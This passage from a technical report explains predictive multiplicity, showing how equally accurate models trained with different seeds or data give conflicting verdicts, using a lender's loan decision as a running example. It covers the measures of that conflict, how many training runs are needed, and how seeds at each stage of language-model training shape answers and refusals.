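The lender's ten models form 45 pairs, 21 of which give conflicting verdicts on the applicant. Her self-consistency is 1 − 2(7)(3)/(10 × 9) = 0.53, so two of the models chosen at random would give her the same verdict slightly more than half the time.

The pairwise disagreement here is 0.47, while the expression 2*q*(1 − *q*) gives 0.42 for a share *q* of 0.7. The expression is right when 0.7 is the true long-run share, but the lender has only the share observed in ten runs. Using that observed share in effect includes pairs that match a model with itself. Those pairs can never disagree, so the result would be too low on average. Dividing by *m*(*m* − 1) leaves them out.

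The possible splits of ten models score as follows:

| Split | Conflict ratio | Pairwise disagreement | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9–1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8–2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 7–3 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 6–4 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

All three measures rank these cases in the same order, but they space them differently. The first dissenting model lowers self-consistency by 0.20, while going from a 6–4 split to 5–5 lowers it by only 0.02. The conflict ratio is easier to use for singling out the most evenly split cases, but pairwise disagreement and self-consistency also work when there are more than two possible verdicts.

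The lowest possible self-consistency depends slightly on the number of models. It is 0.44 for ten models and about 0.495 for 101, the number Cooper and colleagues typically trained, and it approaches 0.5 as the number grows. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 therefore means something a little different for a small set than for a large one.

### Models that give probabilities

Many models produce a probability, which the lender turns into a verdict with a cut-off. Counting verdicts can then exaggerate a conflict or hide one. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) points out that with a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite verdicts though the models barely differ. In an example from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, two models of nearly equal quality put the same case's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 per cent. Both figures are below 50 per cent, so the verdicts match, but a lender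 that set interest rates by risk would charge the applicant very different amounts depending on which model it used.

Two measures use the models' probabilities directly. The viable prediction range, introduced by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any comparable model gives to a case. Hsu and du Pin Calmon's Rashomon capacity condenses the spread of all the models' probabilities into one number. It is 1 when the models' probabilities are identical, and it equals the number of possible answers when every answer has at least one comparable model that is certain of it.

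### Scoring a dataset

For a whole dataset, Frohnapfel and colleagues use *δ*-ambiguity, the share of cases whose conflict ratio is above a threshold *δ*. With *n* cases and *c*ᵢ as the conflict ratio of case *i*,

*A*(*δ*) = (number of cases with *c*ᵢ > *δ*) / *n*.

With a threshold of 0, the measure counts every case where even one model's verdict differs from the rest, which earlier work calls ambiguity. With a threshold of 0.4, it counts only cases that are close to evenly split. Frohnapfel and colleagues write that the measure counts conflict ratios of "at least *δ*", but their formula counts only ratios above *δ*. The difference matters when there are only a handful of models. At a threshold of 0.3, for example, the formula leaves out the lender's applicant, whose ratio is exactly 0.3.

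Watson-Daniels and colleagues also use discrepancy, the largest share of verdicts that could change if the developer replaced its model with a single competing model. Discrepancy can be much smaller than ambiguity because different competing models reverse the verdicts on different people. Marx and colleagues found such a gap when predicting reoffending.

Averages can hide large differences between people. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training records of COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending, 101 times and trained a random forest, which is a group of decision trees, on each sample. About half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning more than 18 per cent of the forests gave the minority verdict. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. These results did not differ by race. On a US income dataset, most people had a self-consistency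 above 0.9, but men's verdicts were less consistent than women's. A lender should therefore calculate its figures for each group of applicants as well as overall.

### How many training runs

A small number of runs can easily miss a real conflict. Suppose a share *q* of all possible runs would dissent from the majority verdict on a case. If the runs are independent, the chance that *m* of them all agree is

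(1 − *q*)^*m* + *q*^*m*.

If a fifth of runs would dissent, the chance that all *m* runs agree is 0.8^*m* + 0.2^*m*, or 33 per cent for five runs, 11 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for twenty. A lender that trained five models would see all five agree on about a third of such applicants and might treat those verdicts as settled. Rarer dissent takes more runs to find. If one run in ten would dissent, ten runs all agree 35 per cent of the time, twenty runs 12 per cent and fifty runs about 0.5 per cent.

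By the same calculation, if ten runs all give the same verdict, the lender can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of runs would give a different one. The limit falls to 14 per cent with twenty matching runs and 3 per cent with a hundred.

Measuring the size of a split takes more runs than detecting one. The standard error of a share *q* estimated from *m* runs is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*). For a true share of 0.3, the standard error is 0.14 with ten runs and 0.05 with a hundred. The lender's ten models are enough to show that the applicant's case is contested, but too few to distinguish a mild split from an even one.

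*Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the number of retrainings that guarantees a given precision. By that formula, 5,000 retrainings keep the error in estimated disagreement to at most 0.08 with 95 per cent probability. This guarantee is cautious, since by ordinary sampling theory the error for a single case with a 70–30 split is about 0.01 after 5,000 runs. Kulynych and colleagues also show that the number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of cases. The lender can use one set of models to score every applicant, so testing 100,000 people takes hardly more training than testing 1,000.

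Apicella and colleagues chose to train 100 networks after checking how much the number affected their results. They resampled the trained networks to see how much the share within the accuracy margin varied. The typical standard deviation of that share was 0.097 with 10 networks, 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. They warn that 100 may not be enough for other datasets or measures. Their check also did not cover how often the qualifying networks conflicted.

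The number of models also affects some measures systematically. If one model in fifty would give a different verdict on a case, training ten models will reveal the conflict 18 per cent of the time, and training a hundred will reveal it 87 per cent of the time. Ambiguity at a threshold of 0 therefore tends to rise as a developer trains more models, even though the chance of each verdict stays the same. An auditor can't fairly compare one lender's ambiguity from ten models with another's from a hundred. Average self-consistency doesn't drift in this way, though it is less precise when there are few models.

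The developer should also plan for the models discarded in step 4, which take as much compute to train as the rest. In a comparison across many datasets, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 2,000 models at a time and set the margin so that at least 200 qualified.

### Why new seeds alone understate conflict

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data for which they knew the correct conflict ratios. The data formed three round clusters. Points in the first all had label 0, points in the last all had label 1, and the middle cluster, which held half the points, was an even mixture of the two. Nothing about a point in the middle cluster indicates its label, so an ideal set of models should split evenly on each of those points and agree on all the others. The *δ*-ambiguity should then be 0.5 at every threshold below 0.5.

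They trained decision trees in four ways, each time varying the depth of the tree, the rule for choosing splits and the seed. When 10,000 trees shared one set of 8,000 points, they conflicted far too little. Giving each tree 8,000 fresh points brought the conflict ratios close to the correct values. The other two methods used bootstrapping, which draws a new training set at random from the existing records, with repeats allowed. Trees trained on 800 points drawn from the original 8,000 also came close to the correct values, and 200 of them did nearly as well as 10,000. These trees did worse than the trees with fresh data only at high thresholds.

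Varying the seed reveals less conflict because the usual algorithm for training a tree calculates the best split at each step, so the seed affects little beyond how ties are broken. Deep trees trained on the same points can therefore memorise the same accidents, such as which points in the middle cluster happened to have label 1. A new sample has different accidents, which lead to different verdicts. The seed has more effect on neural networks, but networks trained on the same records also learn the peculiarities of those records. When Frohnapfel and colleagues repeated a later experiment with neural networks, varying the data again revealed more conflict than varying the seed.

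The artificial data also show why the margin is hard to set. No rule can expect to be right about more than 75 per cent of these points, because half the labels are coin tosses. Yet the best tree scored 78.2 per cent on the test set, probably by luck, since thousands of trees were in effect guessing about a thousand coin tosses and one did unusually well. A margin of two points below that score would have excluded most of the trees that were really just as good. When a developer picks the best of very many models, the margin has to allow for the luck in the winning score, which partly justifies the ten points that Frohnapfel and colleagues chose.

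They then turned to real records from the American Community Survey, with the task of predicting whether a person has a job from 13 facts about them. About 1.8 million records were available, so they could afford to give every model its own sample. They trained 253 decision trees by each of six methods:

- all trees on the same 7,000 records;
- each tree on 2,800 records bootstrapped from those 7,000;
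- each tree on 4,200 records bootstrapped from them;
- each tree on the same records, but with only 12 of the 13 facts;
- each tree on the same records with slight random changes to the entries;
- each tree on 7,000 fresh records.

The trees trained on identical records revealed the fewest conflicts, and leaving out one fact revealed few more. The other four methods found more conflicts and largely agreed on which people were affected. The figures levelled off well before all 253 trees were counted. In tests with five types of model on a range of other datasets, bootstrapping nearly always revealed more conflict than a fixed training set did.

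Bootstrapping produced more near-even splits than fresh records did, but it may overstate how much the lender's real models, trained on all its loans, would conflict. Each bootstrapped tree learned from at most 4,200 records, while each tree trained on fresh records learned from 7,000, and models with less data usually vary more. Drawing as many records as the original set contains reduces the problem but does not remove it, because such a sample includes only about 63 per cent of the distinct records.

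### Comparison with a complete list of models

Retraining only samples the Rashomon set, so it can miss some conflicts. Researchers can count the missed conflicts for small decision trees whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts, because an algorithm called TreeFarms lists every comparable tree. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared its results with their own on three datasets, about reoffending, students who drop out and people's incomes.

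On the reoffending data, TreeFarms listed over two million comparable trees, which gave conflicting verdicts on 52 per cent of cases. The retraining procedure produced only 500 trees and found conflicts on 48 per cent of cases, so it missed about one in thirteen of the cases with conflicting verdicts.

At higher thresholds, retraining gave too many strongly contested cases on two of the datasets and tended to give too few on the third. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the two methods weight models differently. TreeFarms counts every tree on the list equally, while retraining mostly produces the trees a developer would be likely to end up with. The retraining figure seems more relevant to the lender's applicant, because it better reflects how a model the lender might actually have deployed would have treated her.

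The trees in this comparison were tiny. The best tree for the reoffending data had three end points and was right 65 per cent of the time. Nobody can list all the comparable versions of a neural network, so we can't check in the same way how much retraining misses. A conflict ratio above 0 proves that comparable models conflict over a case, but a ratio of 0 may only mean that the developer hasn't found a model that gives a different verdict. The results also hold only for the type of model tested. Even if the trees give an applicant the same verdict, an equally accurate neural network might give a different one.

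### Many comparable models, little conflict

Apicella and colleagues found that the number of comparable models is a poor guide to how often those models conflict. On their tabular datasets, reshuffling the data usually left more networks within the margin than changing the starting weights did, yet those networks conflicted less. On a set of clothing photographs, almost all the networks fell within even a narrow margin, and they typically conflicted on fewer than 20 per cent of images. On a harder set of photographs, conflicts reached about 50 per cent of images.

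Singh and Castillo, in their study of reoffending, worked out the most conflict that a given error rate allows in a set of any size. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a case, the other *K* − *r* are right, and *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs conflict. For a given error rate, the total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. Let *μ* be the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and let *f* be the part of *μ* after the decimal point. Then

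average self-consistency ≥ 1 − 2[*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *f*(1 − *f*)] / (*K*(*K* − 1)).

For the lender's ten models, each wrong about 18 per cent of applicants, *μ* is 1.8 and *f* is 0.8, and the bound is 1 − 2(14.76 − 0.16)/90 = 0.68. At that extreme, each applicant would get a wrong verdict from one or two models, so no applicant would get a unanimous verdict. At the opposite extreme, with the same accuracy figures, all ten models are wrong about the same 18 per cent of applicants and never conflict.

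Singh and Castillo then measured where real models fall between these extremes. They used records of more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a system called RisCanvi has informed decisions about prisoners since 2009. Their models were scoring systems that add up whole-number points and compare the total with a cut-off. They searched for models with similar error rates across groups, found 78 within the narrowest margin they considered, and tested these on 1,881 people released in 2019.

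Two systems drawn at random from the 78 agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time. If each system erred on about 35 per cent of people, roughly the test error of the models the search started from, the bound would have allowed agreement as low as 54 per cent. The systems agreed because they largely erred on the same people. The remaining conflicts mostly concerned people whose totals were close to the cut-off.

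Part of this agreement may come from how Singh and Castillo built the models. They required that no sign of higher risk could lower a score, and they kept only models with similarly small differences in error rates between groups. They suggest that such requirements leave less room for conflict than requiring accuracy alone, which would help explain why other studies of reoffending have found much more conflict. The 78 systems also came from a search for fairer models, and a search designed to reverse verdicts, like the one by Marx and colleagues, might have found more conflict in the same data.

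The study also shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of measure. Two systems disagree on 9 per cent of verdicts. But nearly 70 per cent of the people received the same verdict from all 78 systems, so the choice of system could matter to about 30 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is more useful to a prison service that wants to know how many verdicts would change if it switched systems. The 30 per cent figure is more useful to someone who wants to know how many prisoners could complain that a comparable system would have treated them differently.

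### When retraining costs too much

Some models take too much compute to train a hundred times, and for others, such as logistic regression, retraining with new seeds reveals nothing. Watson-Daniels and colleagues instead choose a person and a target probability, then refit the model with the constraint that its prediction for that person be at most, or at least, the target. The lender could require that the applicant's predicted risk of default be 20 per cent or less. If the refitted model performs almost as well as the original, the data do not rule out the lower figure. Repeating this for a series of targets gives an estimate of her viable prediction range. The method needs a separate series of refits for each person, and it may find predictions that a comparable model *could* make but ordinary training would never produce.

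*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes PRAXIS, an approximation for small decision trees that finds more of the Rashomon set than earlier approximations and runs orders of magnitude faster than listing every tree in the set.

Neural networks have no such lists, but a developer can create variants of a trained network. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) do this with dropout, which is normally used only during training. They either set a random selection of the network's weights to zero or multiply each weight by a random number close to 1. Each draw produces a new network with almost no computation. They keep the networks whose performance stays within the margin and count how often their verdicts conflict.

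The size of the disturbance has to be small enough for most variants to qualify. For one kind of linear model with standardised inputs, Hsu, Li and colleagues prove that a variant stays within the margin *ε* with probability of at least

1 − (1 + *λ*)*pM*/*ε*,

where *p* is the chance of dropping each weight, *M* is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. Dropping fewer weights makes a variant more likely to qualify but also more like the original, which leaves fewer conflicts to find. They derive a similar but looser guarantee for neural networks.

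On six financial and medical datasets, dropout was between 29 and 306 times faster per model than retraining, and it mostly found more conflict within the same margin. On two of the datasets, retraining with new seeds found almost no conflict, while dropout found a good deal. A third method, which adjusts the weights to push each verdict towards the opposite answer, found the most conflict but took over a thousand times as long as dropout. Every variant counted is within the margin, so the extra conflicts are real disagreements within the Rashomon set, and each method can only underestimate the total.

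Dropout requires access to the weights, which an outside auditor often lacks. The variants also stay close to the original network, and Hsu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that for very large networks dropout can therefore find less conflict than retraining. They suggest retraining a few times and then creating variants of each result. If 30 per cent of variants refuse the applicant, it doesn't follow that 30 per cent of training runs would, since no training run produced those variants. Dropout is therefore better suited to finding contested cases than to measuring how evenly comparable runs would split on them.

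Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, get more information from a small number of models, including fine-tuned language models. They average the models' probabilities for a case and measure how far the average is from the cut-off. They also make small random changes to each model's internal representation of the case and measure how much its output moves. If these changes easily flip a verdict, another training run is also more likely to flip it. They prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the models behave, that a case which is stable across the full set of comparable models will very probably look stable in a small ensemble, and that this probability rises quickly with the number of models and random changes.

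In their experiments, small ensembles came close to the full set in deciding which cases needed human review. Where they differed, the small ensembles mostly sent fewer correct verdicts to a person but let more mistakes through. Two small ensembles from the same training procedure can also contradict each other when the average is close to the cut-off. A lender that replaces a hundred training runs with five and a set of disturbances should therefore check a sample of the applicants whom the method classifies as stable, because it would otherwise never notice errors in those cases.

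## How seeds change language models at each stage of training

Suppose the lender replaces its networks with a language model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse". Repeating the training with ten seeds is then less clearly defined, because developers train a language model in stages, each with its own seed. A test that changes only the last stage's seed keeps the results of the earlier stages fixed, so it can miss conflicts that began in those stages.

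### Where the seeds enter

In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the text. It can also change the training examples. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used software that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produced different training examples.

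Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on examples of good answers, such as past loan applications with the correct verdicts. Because the model starts from its pretrained weights, the seed mainly sets the order of the examples. The seed also sets the starting values of some of any weights the developer adds, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes for LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

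Many developers then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers marked better and worse, or reinforcement training, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement training involves more chance because the model's answers are sampled at random. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to find items on a computer screen, in three runs that started from identical weights. In each run, the seed selected 8,000 training prompts, set their order and controlled the sampling.

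### Why developers rarely repeat pretraining

Researchers rarely repeat large training runs with different seeds, mainly because of the cost. The experiments on models with 3 billion parameters (weights) in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens of text, so the researchers trained most configurations once and used three seeds only for the most important one. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) says that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon at this scale and cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method.

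The later stages of training need far less compute, so developers who repeat a stage usually repeat a later one. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers of the open OLMo 2 models repeated the final part of pretraining on three orderings of the same data and averaged the resulting weights. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes repeating supervised fine-tuning with several seeds at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Similarly, the lender would probably download one pretrained model and fine-tune it ten times.

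### How pretraining runs diverge and reconverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far pretraining runs drift apart. They took five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared the models' predictions for 4,662 tokens of text. If one model gives each possible next token *s* a probability *p*(*s*) and another gives it *p*′(*s*), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

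KL = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over tokens and pairs of seeds.

KL divergence compares probabilities and does not count conflicting verdicts. Two models that give "approve" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 favour opposite verdicts, but the divergence between them is less than 0.001.

The models went through four phases:

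1. Until about step 16, they gave every token nearly the same probability, so they resembled one another.
2. From step 16 to 256, they converged sharply as they picked up how common each token is, while still mostly ignoring its context.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context, each in its own way.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly reconverged. The smallest stayed about as far apart as they had been at the start.

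During the third phase, the models grew less alike even as their predictions of the text kept improving.

Nobody has established why only the larger models reconverge. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities, but they didn't test this. They also observe that the fourth phase begins at about the time models form induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They think induction heads may stabilise training, but their evidence is only the timing.

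Even the larger models converged unevenly. Models from different seeds agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended up further apart on rare tokens than at the start. The lender's verdict depends on very few tokens, so high average agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence that the verdict would be the same across seeds.

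### Stable scores and two outlier runs

van der Wal and colleagues pretrained the PolyPythias models and studied all ten seeds at each of the same five sizes, 50 runs in total. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across seeds, and they conclude that language-model training is largely stable. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

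*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. On the two tests they highlight, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four options chosen equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 63 per cent of questions.

These models are small and did no better than guessing on several harder tests, so more capable models may well agree more often. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had barely started to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then choosing the same wrong default answer.

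Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. Simple statistics of their weights departed from the normal pattern long before their scores fell, but reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much money. No outliers appeared at the four smaller sizes. Two outliers are too few to tell whether instability grows with size, but a developer that pretrains only once could get a bad run.

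The seed can also determine whether a model acquires a particular skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which models of the same size fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the PolyPythias models and linked sudden gains in skill to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to draw on for the task. If the three dissenting models in the lender's seven-to-three split can't reliably read a table of debts, the lender has a reason to discount them that is unrelated to this applicant.

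### Fine-tuning: steady averages and changing answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million parameters, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. The macro effect of a seed is the change in overall scores, and the micro effect is the change in individual answers. To measure the micro effect, they define two quantities for a pair of models A and B tested on *N* cases:

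consistency = (number of cases on which A and B give the same answer) / *N*

correct-consistency = (number of cases on which A and B both give the correct answer) / *N*

They average each over the ten possible pairs of the five models. For classification tasks, consistency is therefore the same as the average self-consistency over the whole dataset. Results for three of the yes-or-no tasks were as follows, in per cent, with the standard deviation in percentage points:

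| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Consistency | Correct-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.53 | 0.16 | 96.84 | 92.95 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.05 | 0.24 | 94.78 | 82.44 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.40 | 2.83 | 79.09 | 57.95 |

On BoolQ, accuracy hardly changed from seed to seed, but two models trained from different seeds still gave different answers to 5.22 per cent of the questions. Both were right on 82.44 per cent and both were wrong on the other 12.34 per cent, so each model typically shared more than four-fifths of its errors with the other.

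When a question has only two possible answers, correct-consistency follows from the other figures. If two models disagree, exactly one is right, so

correct-consistency = accuracy − (1 − consistency)/2.

For BoolQ, that gives 85.05 − 2.61 = 82.44. An auditor who knows a yes-or-no system's accuracy and consistency can use this equation to check its reported correct-consistency. Zhou and colleagues' figure for MRPC, a paraphrase test, fails this check and is probably a mistake.

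Accuracy varied widely between seeds on some tasks, such as one version of a small reasoning test, where it averaged 69.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 18 points. Tasks with more training data tended to have higher consistency, but the correlation was moderate (0.41).

The experiment closest to the lender's case, in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024), fine-tuned language models on tables of records with 40 different seeds. Models with accuracy within two percentage points still gave conflicting predictions. Increasing model size does not seem to remove the effect of the seed, since average scores for *Tulu 3* varied noticeably between fine-tuning seeds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the fine-tuning seed produced about twice as much variation as the error bar usually quoted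 for a test score. This variation was larger than the effects of the training recipes being compared.

### Preference and reinforcement training

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that seeds had less effect in preference training than in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained three pretrained models to favour one political party to varying degrees, using three seeds. On all three models, agreement scores varied least between seeds with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. Whether it also reduced variation in a later round of reinforcement training depended on the model and the measure.

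Changing the seed in reinforcement training can leave accuracy almost unchanged but alter other behaviour. In *WinDOM*, the best model's accuracy varied by at most 0.9 percentage points across three seeds on each of three tests. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. With one reward, three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with one run could have reported an effect in either direction.

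### Which stage's seed matters more

Early evidence pointed to fine-tuning as a source of variation between seeds. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes, the largest with roughly 340 million parameters. They used ten pretraining seeds at each size and fine-tuned each resulting model with five more seeds. This let them split the variance in whether a model answers a question correctly into pretraining variance, measured between pretraining runs after averaging over fine-tuning seeds, and fine-tuning variance, measured among models from the same pretraining run.

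On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model had a pretraining variance of 0.007 and a fine-tuning variance of 0.043. Doubling the variance gives the chance that one of two models is right and the other wrong, for the same reason that two runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That chance is 2 × 0.043 = 8.6 per cent for two models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run and 2 × (0.007 + 0.043) = 10 per cent for two from different pretraining runs. The measured disagreement rates were 8.6 and 10.1 per cent. Across tasks and model sizes, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times the pretraining variance.

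Later studies found the opposite when they tested models on material unlike the fine-tuning data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which score other models' answers to guide reinforcement training. They combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size and task, the 25 models were about equally accurate on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers.

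Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 pretraining seeds, which was feasible because their models were tiny and the data artificial. They pretrained the models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to give the angle between two lines joining four cities. The fine-tuning questions used only cities that were all in the Americas or all outside them. On new questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89 per cent of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although the models' pretraining errors were within 5 per cent of one another. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference, except in models near the boundary between success and failure.

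They traced the difference to the internal map of the cities that each model formed in pretraining. Training two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal map raised their accuracy on the mixed questions to about 28 per cent, while training them to imitate the good model's outputs left their accuracy at about 7 per cent. A developer who compared only the pretrained models' outputs could therefore miss the cause.

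*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. The pretraining seed also affected refusals more than the post-training seed did. Per-prompt refusal rates correlated at 0.811 between pretraining seeds and at 0.984 between post-training seeds.

Fine-tuning may largely determine a model's answers to questions that resemble the fine-tuning examples, while its other answers depend on pretraining. This would reconcile these results, because Zhong and colleagues tested models on the task they had been fine-tuned for, where pretraining would have little effect. No study has tested this explanation across all these settings, and the models also differ in design and age. If the explanation is right, the pretraining seed matters most for the lender's unusual applicants, such as someone with three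 part-time jobs and income from abroad.

### Do biases follow the pretrained model?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where language models get their cognitive biases. One example is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality" although the two mean the same thing. They measured 32 biases in two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination.

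Changing the fine-tuning seed moved the bias scores slightly more than it moved scores on a test of knowledge. Some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were much stronger with another. But the overall pattern of biases mostly followed the pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues found that grouping the fine-tuned models by pretrained model produced more distinct groups than grouping them by instruction data (0.104 against 0.028 on a standard measure of separation, where higher means more distinct). The same was true of versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

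The study never compares two pretraining runs of one model, so it doesn't show that a new pretraining seed alone would change the biases. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and pretraining data, and either could explain the difference in their biases. The experiment suggests that a lender worried about a framing effect should not expect a new fine-tuning seed, or even new instruction data, to remove it reliably.

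### What a test plan should include

Varying the seed only in the last stage of training can understate how much a model's verdicts depend on chance. Suppose a lender fine-tunes one pretrained model ten times with different seeds, and all ten versions approve a loan applicant. The fine-tuning seed probably didn't decide the verdict, but if the lender had started from another pretraining run, all ten versions might have refused.

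More fine-tuning runs can't fill this gap. Suppose the lender wants to estimate how often the full procedure gets a case right, using *P* pretraining runs with *F* fine-tuning runs from each. If *V*ₚ is the pretraining variance and *V*f the fine-tuning variance, the variance of the estimate is

*V*ₚ/*P* + *V*f/(*PF*).

Raising *F* shrinks only the second term. With the figures for the largest BERT model, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretraining run give 0.007 + 0.0043 = 0.0113. Two fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs give 0.0014 + 0.0043 = 0.0057, about half as much with the same number of fine-tuned models. The advantage of using several pretraining runs would be larger wherever differences between those runs matter more than they did for BERT.

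A lender that depends on one downloaded model can't usually do this, but it can still state which stages it repeated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states that it varied seeds only in the last of three stages, and warns that the resulting figures depend on the shared starting point and do not measure variation in the full procedure. The lender could likewise report that "ten of ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model approved her", but not that her verdict is independent of the seed.

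If a supplier has released several versions of the same model pretrained with different seeds, the lender should spread its fine-tuning runs across them. Another company's model is a poor substitute, because any conflict could come from different data or design. The test cases should include applications unlike the fine-tuning examples, since conflicts from pretraining are most likely to show up there.

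### What is unknown at frontier scale

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) covers ten 7-billion-parameter models, the largest in these studies to be pretrained with several seeds. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens, and they differed only in their starting weights. That study examined benchmark scores, and the comparisons of individual answers between pretraining seeds described above stop at 3 billion parameters. The studies that repeat fine-tuning include models of up to 70 billion parameters. None of these studies repeats the pretraining of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

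The trends in smaller models do not settle what would happen in frontier models. Larger models reconverged more in Fehlauer and colleagues' study, and the largest BERT model in Zhong and colleagues' study had less pretraining variance than the next largest, though fine-tuning variance grew with size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also predicts less random noise when each training step averages over a large batch of text. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between reward models that shared a pretraining seed and those that did not persisted from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. A deployer of a frontier model therefore has no published basis for estimating how many of its verdicts a new pretraining seed would change.

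## Whether a seed that scores better gives a better model

Suppose the lender tests its ten models on the same 2,000 held-out loans. One of them will score highest, but this may only be luck in which loans were in the test. If the lender deploys that model and discards the rest, or lets its verdict settle the seven-to-three split over the applicant, it is assuming that the top score reflects a better model.

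### Test scores and true accuracy

A model's true accuracy is the share of correct verdicts it would give across everyone who might apply to the lender. Its test score is the share it gets right in one sample. Two models could each be right about 82 per cent of all applicants and still score 82.5 and 81.5 per cent on the same 2,000 loans, if the sample happens to contain more borderline cases that only the first gets right than cases that only the second does. Part of the variance in test scores between training runs comes from differences in true accuracy, which would appear again with new applicants, and the rest comes from which applicants happened to be in the test set.

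Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the two parts separately. The networks sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, and the test set (from a benchmark called CIFAR-10) had 10,000 images. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. The test scores varied as follows, in percentage points:

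| Passes through the training data | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
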